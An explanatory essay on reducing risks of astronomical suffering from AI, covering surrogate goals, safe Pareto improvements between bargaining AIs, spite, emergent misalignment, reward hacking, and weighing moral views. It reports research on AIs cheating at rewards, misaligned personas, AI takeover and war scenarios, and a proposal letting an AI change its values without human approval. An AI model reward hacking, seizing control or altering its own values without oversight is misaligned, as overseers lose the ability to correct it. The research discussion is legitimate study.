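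The researchers tried four methods. The simplest was to explain surrogate goals in the model's instructions. Another was to train the model further so that it responded to threats to burn money as it had responded to ordinary threats. A third split the task into separate conversations, in which the model detected a threat to burn money, translated it into an ordinary threat, and responded to the translation. The model making the final decision was therefore never shown the original, harmless threat. The fourth method was the same, but used a model specially trained to translate.

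Further training matched the original responses best, the methods with separate conversations came close, and simple instructions did much worse. Oesterheld and colleagues also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which someone might burn money without threatening anyone, to check whether the models now overreacted to burning money. Behavior changed by at most about 1–5% with separate conversations, depending on the model, and by about 9% after further training. With simple instructions, it changed by just over 5%, or by more than 10% if the model couldn't reason before answering. They therefore favored separate conversations overall.

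These experiments show that developers can produce the required responses in a simple setting. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now several generations old, and they could only give in or refuse. Some needed special instructions because they would otherwise never give in, or would give in to pointless threats. The scenarios had no real opponent, so they didn't test whether a threatener would switch to the harmless threat.

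### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one type of safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. The agents don't need to agree on what is fair for this to work.

DiGiovanni imagines two AIs negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Both could keep their demands but add a clause that applies only if the other AI has a matching one. If talks fail, the clause allows each to try to take over but forbids using a doomsday device. They might still fight, but the result would be less terrible for both. They could go further by simulating the war and accepting the simulated result.

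*Promises Made, Promises Kept*, by Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), studies versions that rely on promises people can check afterwards, such as a promise not to use a certain weapon.

If everyone gains from these methods, AIs might adopt them without help. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects that they probably will, so its work matters mainly in cases where they wouldn't. An AI might refuse for fear the other side would then bargain harder, or the two might insist on different improvements. In 2024 DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, agents would all choose the same safe Pareto improvement, which would leave none of them worse off than if it had given in completely. The proof assumes that the agents commit simultaneously, can check how each other's commitments would have responded to different commitments, and don't expect to be punished for taking part. Those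 conditions may not hold between real AIs.

The method could also backfire, as insurance sometimes does. An AI that expects a harmless fallback might demand 60% instead of 50%. If it then met an AI that refused the fallback, the higher demand would make a real conflict more likely. DiGiovanni is studying how to keep the fallback from changing an AI's demands.

Safety rules might accidentally rule out these methods. For example, if developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, and a war between AIs then kills all humans, the surviving AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests letting an AI adopt surrogate goals without approval when it can't reach any human, and thinks this exception would add little risk of misalignment. AI companies might hesitate to allow it because an AI could misjudge when the exception applies.

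The Center discussed proposals for AI companies at a workshop in February 2026 and published its research agenda in April. It has since begun testing whether models make commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes a workflow and next steps for these tests, which are at an early stage. No one has yet shown that the tests predict how powerful AIs would bargain.

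### Preventing spite and malevolence

In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton define spite as wanting, for its own sake, to frustrate what others want, at least under some conditions. This includes vengefulness and hatred of particular groups. A spiteful AI might cause suffering because it values suffering, and spite could also make ordinary conflicts more likely.

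Suppose an AI can split 100 units evenly with a rival or start a war that destroys 40 of them, with a 70% chance of winning the other 60. On average, war leaves it with 42 units and its rival with 18. An AI that cares only about its own share prefers the 50 units it gets from peace. An AI that subtracts a fraction *s* of its rival's share from its own values peace at 50 − 50*s* and war at 42 − 18*s*, so it prefers war once *s* is above a quarter.

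Macé and colleagues describe several ways that training could produce spite:

- Other agents may give way to an opponent that is willing to hurt itself to hurt them, so spite can pay off.
- If only the highest-scoring agent wins, lowering everyone else's score is as good as raising your own.
- An AI that imitates people may pick up their desire for revenge.
- An AI may extend a useful habit of punishing cheats to cases where punishment does no good.

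Proposals for reducing spite in AI include scoring agents by their own results instead of their rank, removing vengeful examples from training data, and using fewer zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is another's loss. Some of these changes could be easy to make, but zero-sum games can be useful in training. In *SPIRAL*, researchers trained language models by having them play games such as tic-tac-toe and a simple form of poker against themselves, which improved their performance on eight reasoning tests by up to 10%. Developers might not give up such improvements without good evidence that these games cause spite.

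The Center on Long-Term Risk has studied whether reinforcement learning on games of this kind makes models spiteful, but had not published its results as of its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*. Most of the published evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment, such as the experiments with insecure code.

Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, also found the effect after reinforcement learning. They identified patterns of activity inside the models that correspond to misaligned personas. A "toxic persona" pattern had the strongest influence and could predict whether a model would misbehave. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored alignment.

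The Center has helped develop a preventive method called inoculation prompting. During training, researchers add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behavior, so the model learns to associate the behavior with the instruction rather than with its usual character. They leave the instruction out when people use the model. Anthropic found that this prevented the wider misalignment that can follow when models learn to cheat at their tasks.

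Other results suggest the danger is less general. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, researchers used only reinforcement learning to train a model to cheat and saw almost no misalignment beyond the cheating. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) questions whether the models' bad behavior reflects a single, consistent persona. If it doesn't, removing one trait may do little to remove the others.

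Even if a method reduces spite at first, the effect might not last. Removing spite early in training could help permanently if an AI's final goals develop from its early motives, but if further training overrides those motives, developers would need to change what they reward throughout training. Macé and colleagues don't know which scenario is closer to the truth, and they are not confident that anyone can reduce spite in a misaligned AI.

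They still judge work against spite moderately more likely to do good than harm. Their main worry is that rivals might offer an aligned AI worse deals if it seemed less spiteful. They expect this effect to be small, because rivals may not know how spiteful the AI is, and the effect wouldn't matter if the AI were misaligned. Developers would also need to leave AIs able to punish cheating when punishment is useful. Upside-focused people have a reason to support the work too, since the Center on Long-Term Risk thinks preventing malicious personas probably also reduces extinction risk.

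### Failing gracefully

Developers could also try to influence how an AI behaves if alignment fails. The Center on Long-Term Risk would prefer a cooperative misaligned AI to an uncooperative one, and one that stays on Earth to one that settles space. Features that take effect only after alignment fails should do little harm to upside-focused people, because they would already have lost most of the future they wanted. But if an AI avoided settling space even when alignment succeeded, they could lose almost all of that future.

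Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* tentatively proposes a design for AIs that learn to cheat for rewards. Developers would give the AI harmless reward-seeking traits and try to make flawed training strengthen those traits instead of something more dangerous, much as a dam's spillway directs floodwater. This could go wrong if the AI became less harmless as it found better ways to get rewards.

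Another option is to delay building human values into an AI. Gloor suggests that an AI that helps with one important task in a restricted field may pose very different s-risks from one that tries to learn everything people value. The narrower AI's goals would contain less detail about human values, so an error would have less to reverse. People would also have more time to decide what goals a more powerful AI should have.

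A short delay should matter little to upside-focused people, but a long one could let a less careful developer get ahead. A limited AI might also follow orders from whoever controls it, including someone malevolent. Gloor thinks one of the most important questions for further research is how different approaches to alignment affect s-risks, so the case for this option rests mostly on argument.

### Wider moral concern and better institutions

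The Center for Reducing Suffering puts more emphasis on values and politics. Ajantaival (2025), in *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, published by the Center, compares this approach to general health advice. Exercise and a good diet protect people from many diseases, even if nobody knows which one they would otherwise get. Similarly, reducing cruelty, fanaticism and indifference to suffering might make many kinds of s-risk less likely. Ajantaival thinks these dangers are worst in combination, so keeping all of them fairly low is better than eliminating one.

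These measures are broad, but most upside-focused people could support them. Ajantaival compares preventing extinction to buying more tickets in a lottery whose results include s-risks. Reducing s-risks improves the tickets we already have. Reducing political polarization and increasing international cooperation would also help with many other problems. Many people already work on both for this reason, so a small group of longtermists may add little.

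Encouraging concern for more kinds of beings could prevent suffering that people would otherwise ignore. But future people who valued digital minds or wild animals might create more of them, including some with miserable lives. An AI trained to care about more beings could also harm more of them if it were almost but not quite aligned. Promoting one set of values may also provoke others to promote the opposite, so DiGiovanni recommends presenting neglected arguments in ways that people with different views would welcome.

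Gloor thinks values and culture may be easier to influence than advanced AI, and that the work requires less technical knowledge. But these changes would last only if humans stayed in control of the future, whereas designs against spite and reckless bargaining might matter most if a misaligned AI took over. Ajantaival acknowledges that there is no clear agreement on which broad measures are most promising.

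### When to start

Gloor admitted in 2023 that it might be too early to design specific safeguards against s-risks. Useful alignment work had been difficult before it became clear that deep learning could lead to human-level AI, and s-risk research might face the same problem. He suggested that researchers watch for good opportunities and act once they had a clearer idea of what powerful AI would look like.

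Language models have since made some experiments possible, but the Center on Long-Term Risk still sees no path to catastrophe as especially likely. It chose to study personas partly because the lessons might apply to many futures. By mid-2026, according to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026), it had decided to focus on malevolent personas.

Waiting could rule out some options, such as surrogate goals, which DiGiovanni thinks may work only if an AI adopts them before making other bargaining commitments. But pushing for a poorly understood safeguard now could make conflict worse. The Center plans to keep working on the theory and testing models before asking companies for expensive changes.

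The Center's work on safe Pareto improvements still has unanswered questions. The Center says that its very limited capacity is holding back progress, and in August 2026 it planned a four-week online course to train more researchers. It had sought $400,000 in donations to meet the whole organisation's 2026 budget. A large funder could easily provide that much, but might struggle to spend many times more on targeted measures until the field has more researchers and better-tested projects.

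## The argument for a package, premise by premise

Few of the targeted measures have had a serious test, so the case for a package depends on how much they would have to achieve. Gloor's 2023 argument has five steps:

1. Alignment work is a high priority on upside-focused views.
2. Extra alignment work may raise or lower s-risks, and it is hard to say which.
3. Whatever that effect is, it is probably smaller than the effect of the best targeted measures.
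4. Targeted measures cost upside-focused people little.
5. So the longtermist community can put together a package that aims at successful alignment and reduces s-risks on balance.

Gloor leaves the fourth step mostly implicit. The second step matters less than it seems to. A package would be easier to build if alignment work clearly reduced s-risks, and even if alignment work clearly raised them, enough targeted work against s-risks might still make up for the harm.

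### What the community's alignment work adds

Upside-focused people want alignment to succeed because they expect the future to be good if it does. Not everyone expects this. When CaML, an AI alignment research group, ran a poll in 2026 on whether s-risk work in AI is more important at the margin than existential risk work, one respondent wasn't sure, on utilitarian grounds, that a future in which we survive is better than nothing, or better than leaving the universe to aliens.

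A commenter on Gloor's appeal similarly thought people underestimate how likely the future is to be bad, or at least not very good, on any plausible moral view. Someone replied with a guess that if the community's wisest members studied the question for a year, there was less than a 10% chance they would conclude that the future is bad in expectation by the values of people who weight happiness and suffering about equally. But someone who did expect a bad future would probably count as downside-focused in practice, so the first step is fairly safe for the people it concerns.

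It is less clear how much of the benefit depends on the community. AI companies would do some alignment work anyway, which limits both the good and the harm the community can do. If companies would achieve 80% of the results alone, the community adds only the remaining 20%. Companies have less reason to work on s-risks, so targeted measures look better by comparison.

*Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent* argues that the reason people sometimes give for dismissing s-risk research, that AI systems will soon be able to do it for us, would also make much alignment work obsolete. Many alignment researchers think companies will align AI anyway on tasks that people can check, and that fairly limited models could then help with harder tasks at little risk. If so, AI will take over a good deal of both kinds of research. The reasons for people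 to do some alignment research now also apply to s-risk research. People need practice to recognise good work, and they need to produce examples for training the AIs that will do the rest.

### Is the effect on s-risks small?

Gloor gives two reasons to expect alignment work to affect s-risks less than the best targeted measures do. One is that we don't know whether its effect is good or bad, and the other is that the effect is indirect.

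Not knowing whether a project will do good or harm is a weak reason to think its average effect is small. The average is small only if the good and bad possibilities roughly cancel. A project that is equally likely to prevent 10 units of suffering or cause 10 has an average effect of zero. A project that is equally likely to prevent 100 units or cause 20 prevents 40 on average, although we are just as unsure whether it will help.

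We may be unsure whether the average is positive or negative, but it could still be far from zero. Similarly, if you know that a large salary and a large tax bill have both gone through your bank account, but not how large each was, you can't tell whether you are overdrawn, and your balance could be thousands above or below zero.

Suppose our estimate of the effect follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and we think there is a 60% chance that the effect is good. Then *μ* is about 0.25*σ*. If *σ* is 4 units per million dollars, the expected effect is 1 unit, which a decent targeted measure could beat. If *σ* is 400, the expected effect is 100. So being unsure of the sign makes the expected effect small only relative to *σ*, and *σ* is very large when the effect involves galaxies full of minds.

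A better reason is that any effect of alignment work on s-risks is a by-product, and by-products are usually weaker than effects a project was chosen to produce. St Jules made this argument about hedging.

However, alignment work isn't very indirect. Gloor's own strategy for reducing s-risks is to shape the lasting goals of powerful AI systems, which is also what alignment researchers are trying to do. Their work may therefore have a strong effect on s-risks even if they don't intend it to. The advantage of targeted measures is also doubtful, because a measure that never works has no effect. Another respondent to the CaML poll doubted that much alignment work is especially useful against s-risks, but agreed that such work should get priority if it existed. Research on surrogate goals is a partial answer, since an ordinary alignment programme would have little reason to include it.

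Alignment work may cause a lot of suffering in the worst case, even if its average effect is small. *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* warns that the worst near misses may contain more suffering than the average s-risk. Suppose alignment work has a 99% chance of preventing 1 unit of suffering and a 1% chance of leading to a near miss that causes 99. Its average effect is zero. If the chance of a near miss is really 2%, the work causes 1 unit on average, and if it is 5%, it causes 4. Nobody can estimate that chance so precisely. If 5% is a reasonable figure, the targeted part of a robustly positive package must offset 4 units of expected suffering, even if our best guess is that alignment work's average effect is zero.

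Whether a package reduces suffering also depends on how much is spent on each part. Suppose a million dollars of alignment work causes 0.1 units of suffering and a million dollars of targeted work prevents 2 units, 20 times as much. A community that spends $100 million on alignment and $2 million on targeted work still causes a net 6 units of suffering. It would have to spend more than $5 million on targeted work to reduce suffering overall.

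Gloor's conclusion doesn't depend on alignment work having only a small effect on s-risks. If the work reduces them a great deal, the case for the package is stronger. The argument requires only that the work could not do more harm than the community could offset with targeted measures at a price it would accept. This assumption is weaker than Gloor's third step and easier to defend, though nobody has good estimates of the harm or of the cost of offsetting it.

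### What upside-focused people give up

For upside-focused people, the main drawback of targeted measures is probably that they take researchers away from alignment work. Gloor thinks alignment researchers are best placed to design safeguards against s-risks, because the work requires understanding how powerful AI systems function. Both parts of the package therefore need the same few people.

If the value of alignment research grows with the square root of the number of researchers, moving five out of a hundred researchers to s-risk work reduces that value by about 2.5%. The loss would be larger if the five were unusually good, and smaller if what they learned about s-risks also helped with alignment.

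An upside-focused person would find this package much better than doing nothing but slightly worse than putting everyone on alignment. The argument shows that a package can be good on both kinds of view, but this person needs a further reason to choose it, such as doubt about their own values or a wish to cooperate. They also need some confidence that the 2.5% would achieve something. Gloor accepts that s-risks wouldn't deserve much of the community's attention if even the best-placed researchers could do nothing about them.

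### When to go ahead despite a possible backfire

Gloor sees alignment as one case of a more general problem, which he calls a deliberation ladder. A project looks good, then someone notices a way it could backfire, then someone else finds a reason to doubt that it would, and the verdict may keep changing as long as people keep thinking about it.

He gives two other examples. Recruiting more people to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the best ways of doing good, could help many causes but might dilute what makes the movement useful. Economic growth makes people better off but might speed up AI before anyone knows how to make it safe. In both cases, Gloor would go ahead and take specific steps to control the danger. He thinks this is most likely to be right under two conditions:

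- The safeguards will be reasonably effective and practical when they matter most.
- More research on the ladder would teach us little.

The first condition is easier to meet for a growing movement than for AI. Organisers can see whether new members understand the movement's ideas, and can slow down recruitment or improve training if they don't. With AI, there may be no second chance after a near miss, so safeguards have to be ready before the first AI that could cause one, and companies have to use them. Economic growth is a closer but less reassuring parallel, because it could make AI arrive too soon, and that might also be impossible to undo.

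For now, people can only hope that the first condition will be met. Specific safeguards may have to wait until people know more about powerful AI, but alignment work can't, so the community would accept the possible harm before working out how to protect against it. This is less reckless than it sounds, because most of the harm would come only when somebody builds an AI powerful enough to cause it. But if the safeguards are late or never developed, the community will have funded alignment work without the protection that was meant to accompany it.

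Gloor can reconcile the second condition with his view that the effect of different alignment approaches on s-risks is among the most important questions to study. Upside-focused people would want alignment work to continue whether or not it raises s-risks overall, so learning whether it does might change little. But evidence that one approach is much more dangerous than another could still change which projects get funded.

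But learning whether alignment work increases or reduces suffering overall could be worthwhile if offsetting the possible harm is expensive. Suppose targeted work prevents 4 units of suffering per million dollars, and the community spends $100 million on alignment. If alignment work might cause 0.1 units per million, offsetting the harm takes only $2.5 million, and the community may as well spend it and stop worrying. If alignment work might cause 2 units per million, offsetting the harm takes $50 million, and finding out that the work is harmless would free most of that money for other things. So this research has little value only if the possible harm per dollar is small compared with the suffering that targeted work prevents per dollar, which is close to what Gloor's third step was meant to establish.

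### Buhler's objection

In March 2026 Jim Buhler examined a similar package, for AI safety and animals. Buhler argues that preventing an AI takeover keeps humans in power, and humans farm animals. Even if people eventually abolish factory farms, more animals will suffer on them in the meantime than if an AI had taken over and ended farming. The effect on wild animals might outweigh this, but Buhler thinks nobody can say whether that effect is good or bad. One writer was 65% confident that humans will benefit wild animals by reducing their numbers. Buhler sees no reason to prefer that figure to 37%, which would reverse the conclusion.

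Buhler concludes only that we have no good grounds for calling AI safety good for animals, not that it is bad for them. Pairing it with work to make AI go well for animals might solve the problem, but Buhler sees two requirements. The animal work must be good for humans, or at least harm them less than AI safety helps them. There must also be enough of it to make up for any harm AI safety does to animals, which is hard to judge when the size of that harm is so uncertain. Buhler compares this to supporting faster AI progress together with AI safety. Some mix of the two may well be good for humanity, but it would be hard to find the right one.

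The comments on *Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty* show how easily such an estimate can be wrong. One commenter calculated that spending $600 on campaigns to free hens from cages would offset the harm to farmed animals from saving a human life. St Jules replied that the calculation should include the person's descendants and rising meat consumption, which could matter more than everything else in it. St Jules also worried that cage-free campaigns might harm hens, at least in the short term, because more hens die on cage-free farms. The argument therefore also requires that the added work actually helps the group it is meant to help.

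Measures against s-risks can fairly easily meet the requirement not to harm upside-focused people. Several targeted measures, such as research on cooperation between AIs, should help them too.

Getting the amounts right is much harder. Suppose reasonable estimates of the harm from a million dollars of alignment work range from 0.1 to 10 units, and estimates of the good from a million dollars of targeted work range from 0.5 to 5. Offsetting a dollar of alignment work would then take two cents of targeted work in the best case and $20 in the worst. A community that spends $100 million on alignment would need to spend $2 billion on targeted measures to be sure of doing no net harm, and the field couldn't use even a small fraction of that.

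A defender can reply that the community doesn't need to find the exact amount, because any amount above the minimum will do as long as enough alignment work remains to satisfy upside-focused people. With the invented scores for the two-project package, the acceptable share ran from 20% to about 91%. The reply helps if the minimum is uncertain by a factor of two or three, but not much if it is uncertain by a factor of a thousand.

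A better reply is to choose safeguards that act on the same danger that alignment work might increase. Let *N* be the suffering we should expect from near misses without the community's alignment work. Suppose that work raises the risk by a proportion *g*, and a safeguard prevents a share *f* of whatever near misses would otherwise occur. The expected suffering is then

*N*(1 + *g*)(1 − *f*),

which is less than *N* if

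*f* > *g*/(1 + *g*).

In the less favorable dartboard example, the chance of a near miss rose from 0.24 to 0.36, so *g* is a half and the safeguard has to prevent more than a third of near misses. This threshold doesn't depend on how bad a near miss would be, because *N* cancels out. Cage-free campaigns and malaria prevention don't have this advantage, because they affect animals through different routes and we have to estimate the size of each effect.

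This removes the largest unknown, but *f* and *g* are still guesses. Each safeguard also covers only one danger. A design that prevents sign errors does nothing about threats against an AI with human values. Those threats would need something like surrogate goals, and neither safeguard would stop a cruel ruler from giving orders to a well-aligned AI.

Another difference between the two cases favors the defender. On Buhler's account, AI safety is sure to do some harm to farmed animals, and only the benefits are speculative. Alignment work, by contrast, might reduce s-risks on its own by producing AIs that avoid creating suffering minds. But an s-risk package would be harder to check than a campaign for hens, because people can count hens and see whether farms have changed how they keep them, but can't count the near misses that a safeguard has prevented. Mistakes in the package could therefore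 go unnoticed until it was too late to correct them.

Buhler's original concern applies to s-risk packages too. A package that is good on upside-focused views and lowers s-risks could still be bad for farmed animals in this century. Anyone who requires a portfolio to be good for every group would have to add something that helps farmed animals.

### Funding only the safest alignment work

The community could fund only the alignment approaches that look safe on both kinds of view, instead of doing risky alignment work and making up for it. *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* calls the downside-focused version of this "worst-case AI safety", which means favoring the approaches least likely to fail in especially bad ways.

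Besides making AI correctable and giving people more time, Gloor suggested approval-directed systems, which would do what a human overseer would approve of after thinking about the situation for a very long time. This should lead to fewer bad decisions than learning from the overseer's immediate reactions. He also hoped that research on bargaining and decision theory, at places like the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would help people build AIs that reliably find outcomes in which everyone gains.

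If researchers could reliably identify safe approaches, nobody would need to estimate how much harm to offset. Along these lines, Byrnes suggested in 2021 looking at each risky publication and trying to change it to remove the danger but keep the benefit. St Jules doubted that much technical work is harmless on every reasonable view. If that is right, limiting research to safe approaches would stop a lot of work that upside-focused people consider essential, and companies might do some of it anyway with less care.

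Even when both sides like an approach, they may disagree about how far to take it. Gloor expected their priorities to diverge once researchers had dealt with the obvious worst failures. Suppose a project could cut the risk of a terrible near miss from 0.1% to 0.01%. Someone who thinks near misses account for most expected suffering would find few projects better. An upside-focused person who regards a near miss as no worse than any other failure would value the project only for raising the chance of a good future, by at most 0.09 percentage points. To them, a second project that raised that chance from 50% to 51% would be worth about 11 times as much. In a package, upside-focused people can move on to the second project while someone else finishes the first.

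The two policies are easy to combine. If two approaches to alignment are about equally promising, choosing the safer one leaves less harm to offset. The poll respondent who doubted that s-risk work is distinctive thought that concern about s-risks might at most be a reason to prioritise correctable AI. If that is right, s-risk work would add little to the safest alignment work, and a separate budget for it would be hard to justify.

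### Funding only targeted measures

Someone might also ask why the community should fund alignment work at all if targeted measures do more to reduce s-risks and may do no harm. Spending everything on those measures could be robustly positive. Work against malicious personas, for example, probably also reduces extinction risk a little, so it may be better than doing nothing on both kinds of view.

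Without alignment work in the portfolio, upside-focused people would get almost none of what they want. A rule that only requires a portfolio to be better than nothing can't explain why this matters, because a tiny benefit satisfies it as easily as a huge one. The case for including alignment work depends on how much is at stake for upside-focused people.

The proposal is stronger if other people are already paying for alignment. A commenter on *Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty* argued that we should try to improve the whole universe's portfolio, not just our own or our community's. If companies and governments fund plenty of alignment research, the world could have a good mix of alignment work and s-risk measures even if longtermists paid only for targeted measures. This argument is weaker if companies don't also try to solve problems that will appear only in much more powerful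 systems. The s-risk field is also still too small to absorb a large share of the community's money.

Downside-focused people who expect alignment to fail may also prefer targeted measures, some of which would also work on misaligned AIs. Upside-focused people who expect alignment to fail have much less to gain from these measures.

The respondent to CaML's poll raised the more extreme possibility that someone worried about s-risks might want alignment to go worse and AI to become more capable, hoping it would kill everyone rather than cause vast suffering. The respondent doubted that many people would accept this. A package gives people who fear near misses a much better option that other people can support.

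### The portfolio Gloor recommended in 2018

Gloor's earlier essay recommended a portfolio for people who are completely uncertain between upside- and downside-focused views. This portfolio relied more on projects that both sides like and less on making up for harm. The table summarises what Gloor thought of the main candidates.

| Work | Upside-focused views | Downside-focused views | Place in the portfolio |
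|---|---|---|---|
| AI policy and strategy | Very valuable | Very valuable, especially if it prevents arms races | High priority |
| AI alignment | Very valuable | Neutral to strongly positive, depending on care | High priority, perhaps with a focus on avoiding the worst failures |
| Building healthy communities around AI policy and safety | Valuable | Valuable | Included |
| International cooperation, concern for non-human minds, better decisions by institutions | Probably good | Probably good | Good candidates |
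| Preventing extinction from pandemics and nuclear war | Very valuable | Unpromising and possibly harmful | Depends on the person's views |
| Targeted work against s-risks | Not a main priority | Very valuable | Included, partly to offset harm from other work |

Gloor would add work on pandemics and nuclear war to the portfolio as a high priority for people who lean towards upside-focused views or give a lot of weight to leaving the decision to our descendants. He would also add it if the field offered exceptionally good opportunities that were unlikely to do more harm, by the standards of downside-focused views, than the rest of the portfolio could do good.

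Gloor didn't say what share of the budget each kind of work should get. He also noted that the actual community might not be completely uncertain, since most of its members seemed to hold upside-focused views.

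## Weighing moral views against each other

Gloor's 2018 portfolio didn't include percentages, and requiring a package to be robustly positive doesn't determine them. In the two-project example, the worst-case scores for alignment work are +10 on the upside-focused view and −1 on the downside-focused view, while those for the targeted measure are −1 and +4. Any budget that gives the targeted measure between 20% and about 91% is positive on both views. Someone unsure which view is right needs another rule to choose a figure within that range, and some leading rules give a figure outside it.

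Suppose a person gives the upside-focused view a 70% chance of being right and the downside-focused view 30%. They use the worst-case scores out of caution, and returns are constant.

### Adding up the scores

The most popular rule among philosophers for handling moral uncertainty is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. An act's choiceworthiness on a moral theory is the strength of the reasons for doing it if that theory is right. To apply the rule, you multiply the act's choiceworthiness on each theory by your credence in that theory (how likely you think it is to be right), add up the results and choose the act with the highest total. MacAskill and colleagues argue that because expected value is the standard way to handle uncertainty about facts, it should also be the standard way to handle uncertainty about morality.

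Let *k* again be the number of upside-view units that one downside-view unit is worth. The expected scores are:

- **Alignment work:** 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × *k* = 7 − 0.3*k*
- **Targeted measure:** 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 4*k* = 1.2*k* − 0.7

Alignment work and the targeted measure are equally good when *k* is about 5.1. The whole budget should go to alignment work if *k* is lower and to the targeted measure if it is higher. At the threshold, every split is equally good, so a mix is never better than both extremes.

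This is Landsburg's argument with moral theories in place of charities, and it is awkward for Gloor's proposal because someone who follows this rule has no reason to choose a package unless returns diminish. Spending everything on alignment might also do harm according to a view that this person thinks has a 30% chance of being right. A defender of the rule would answer that the gain according to the other view is worth the risk.

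### Comparing what is at stake

The rule gives no answer without a value for *k*, and it is hard to see where that value would come from. *Making decisions under moral uncertainty* quotes MacAskill's version of the problem, "For which theory is there more at stake?", and borrows an example from the philosopher Christian Tarsney. Hedonistic and preference utilitarianism differ only in whether they value pleasure and the absence of pain or the satisfaction of preferences, yet neither theory contains an exchange rate between an hour of pleasure and a satisfied preference.

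Theories with less in common are even harder to compare. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant contrast a theory that only sorts acts into permitted and forbidden with one that only ranks outcomes as better or worse. MacAskill and colleagues think a universal scale of choiceworthiness might cover different theories, but many philosophers doubt it could cover these two.

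Upside- and downside-focused views can both measure happiness and suffering, but there is more than one way to put them on a common scale. Suppose a downside-focused view gives suffering 100 times as much weight, relative to happiness, as the total view does. Happiness could count equally on both views, with suffering counting 100 times as much on the downside-focused view. Or suffering could count equally on both, with happiness counting a hundredth as much on the downside-focused view. The downside-focused view ranks futures identically either way, but it has 100 times as much at stake on the first scale.

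That choice can reverse a decision. Someone might have 90% credence in weighting happiness and suffering equally and 10% in giving suffering 100 times the weight. They can either cut the risk of Gloor's astronomical suffering by one percentage point or raise the chance of astronomical paradise by two. Using the earlier scores, if happiness has the same value on both views, cutting the risk is worth about 0.31 and raising the chance of paradise 0.20. If suffering has the same value on both views instead, cutting the risk is worth about 0.03 and raising the chance of paradise 0.18. Neither moral view provides a reason to prefer one of these scales.

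Variance normalisation puts moral theories on a common scale by giving their scores the same variance across the available options, regardless of what the theories mean. Owen Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Toby Ord proposed the method, which Davis (2025) describes in *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments*. In the two-project example, the upside scores are 11 units apart and the downside scores are 5 units apart, so a downside unit is worth 11/5, or 2.2, upside units. That is below the threshold of 5.1, so all the money goes to alignment work.

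With only two options, this method always follows whichever view has more than half the credence. With more options, the result can depend on ones that nobody would choose. For example, adding a third project that scores −50 on the upside-focused view and 0 on the downside-focused view greatly widens the spread of upside scores. Equalising the spreads then makes a downside unit worth about 12 upside units, so all the money moves from alignment work to the targeted measure, even though the third project gets none.

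Davis, who runs the research organisation Rethink Priorities, adds that nobody has settled what to do with extreme scores. Statisticians may drop outliers, shrink them or give them extra weight, depending on what produced them. It isn't clear which of these cases an extreme moral theory resembles.

### Fanaticism

Adding up scores also lets a theory settle a person's decision even if they think the theory is almost certainly wrong, provided it assigns large enough stakes. Philosophers call this fanaticism. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. The first room contains a collapsed person, and there is a 50% chance that the second contains four people. A utilitarian theory scores entering the first room −2 and the second −1. A theory with a strict duty to save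 anyone in immediate danger scores entering the first room −1,000 and the second −10,000.

The robot's designers give the strict theory 1% credence. The expected scores are −11.98 for the first room and −100.99 for the second, so the robot enters the first, even though the second scores better on the theory with 99% credence. Szabo and colleagues prove that maximising expected choiceworthiness is as fanatical as a rule can be on their definition. One of their alternatives ranks acts by the median score, weighted by credence, and isn't fanatical at all. But when there are only two theories, the weighted median is the score on the more credible one, so this rule avoids fanaticism by ignoring the less credible theory. This rule would also put the whole budget into alignment work.

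Large populations create the same difficulty within population ethics. In 2017 Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord showed that as the number of lives at stake grows, adding up expected moral value leads people towards the options that rank best on the total view and its close relatives, even if they have little credence in those theories. This happens because the stakes on the total view keep growing with the number of lives, while those on some of its rivals stop growing.

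*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2020) gives an example where the total view and average utilitarianism can disagree. Ten billion people have well-being 1, and we could either raise them all to 2 or add new people at 1.5. On the total view, adding people is better if we add enough. On average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average well-being, raising everyone to 2 is always better, because adding people at 1.5 can never lift the average above 1.5.

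Suppose we give the total view 1% credence and average utilitarianism 99%, and choose the scale so that both assign the same value to helping existing people. Adding people then has higher expected value than helping existing people if more than about 350 billion are added. That number is tiny compared with estimates of how many minds could live around a single star.

Strongly suffering-focused views can dominate average utilitarianism in the same way. Most of them also add up what happens to each individual, and Tarsney and Thomas note that on such views the stakes almost always become astronomical as numbers grow, "whether positive or negative". A small credence that suffering matters most could therefore outweigh a large credence in a theory insensitive to numbers.

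When a suffering-focused view is weighed against the total view, a larger population favors neither, because the stakes on both views grow in proportion to it. The result depends on the weight given to suffering and the common scale used to compare the views. In flawed paradise, for example, 1% of beings are miserable. If someone has 10% credence in the suffering-focused view and 90% in the total view, and happiness is worth the same on both, this future is bad in expectation only if the suffering-focused view's weight on suffering is above about 980. At 1% credence in that view, the weight has to be above about 9,800.

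The strictest forms of negative utilitarianism easily pass this test. They give the worst suffering effectively infinite weight, so any credence in them above zero decides the choice. But if both views give suffering the same weight and the negative view gives happiness none, we need about 99% credence in the negative view for flawed paradise to be bad in expectation. So the same view can dominate or hardly matter, depending on how we set the scale for comparing views.

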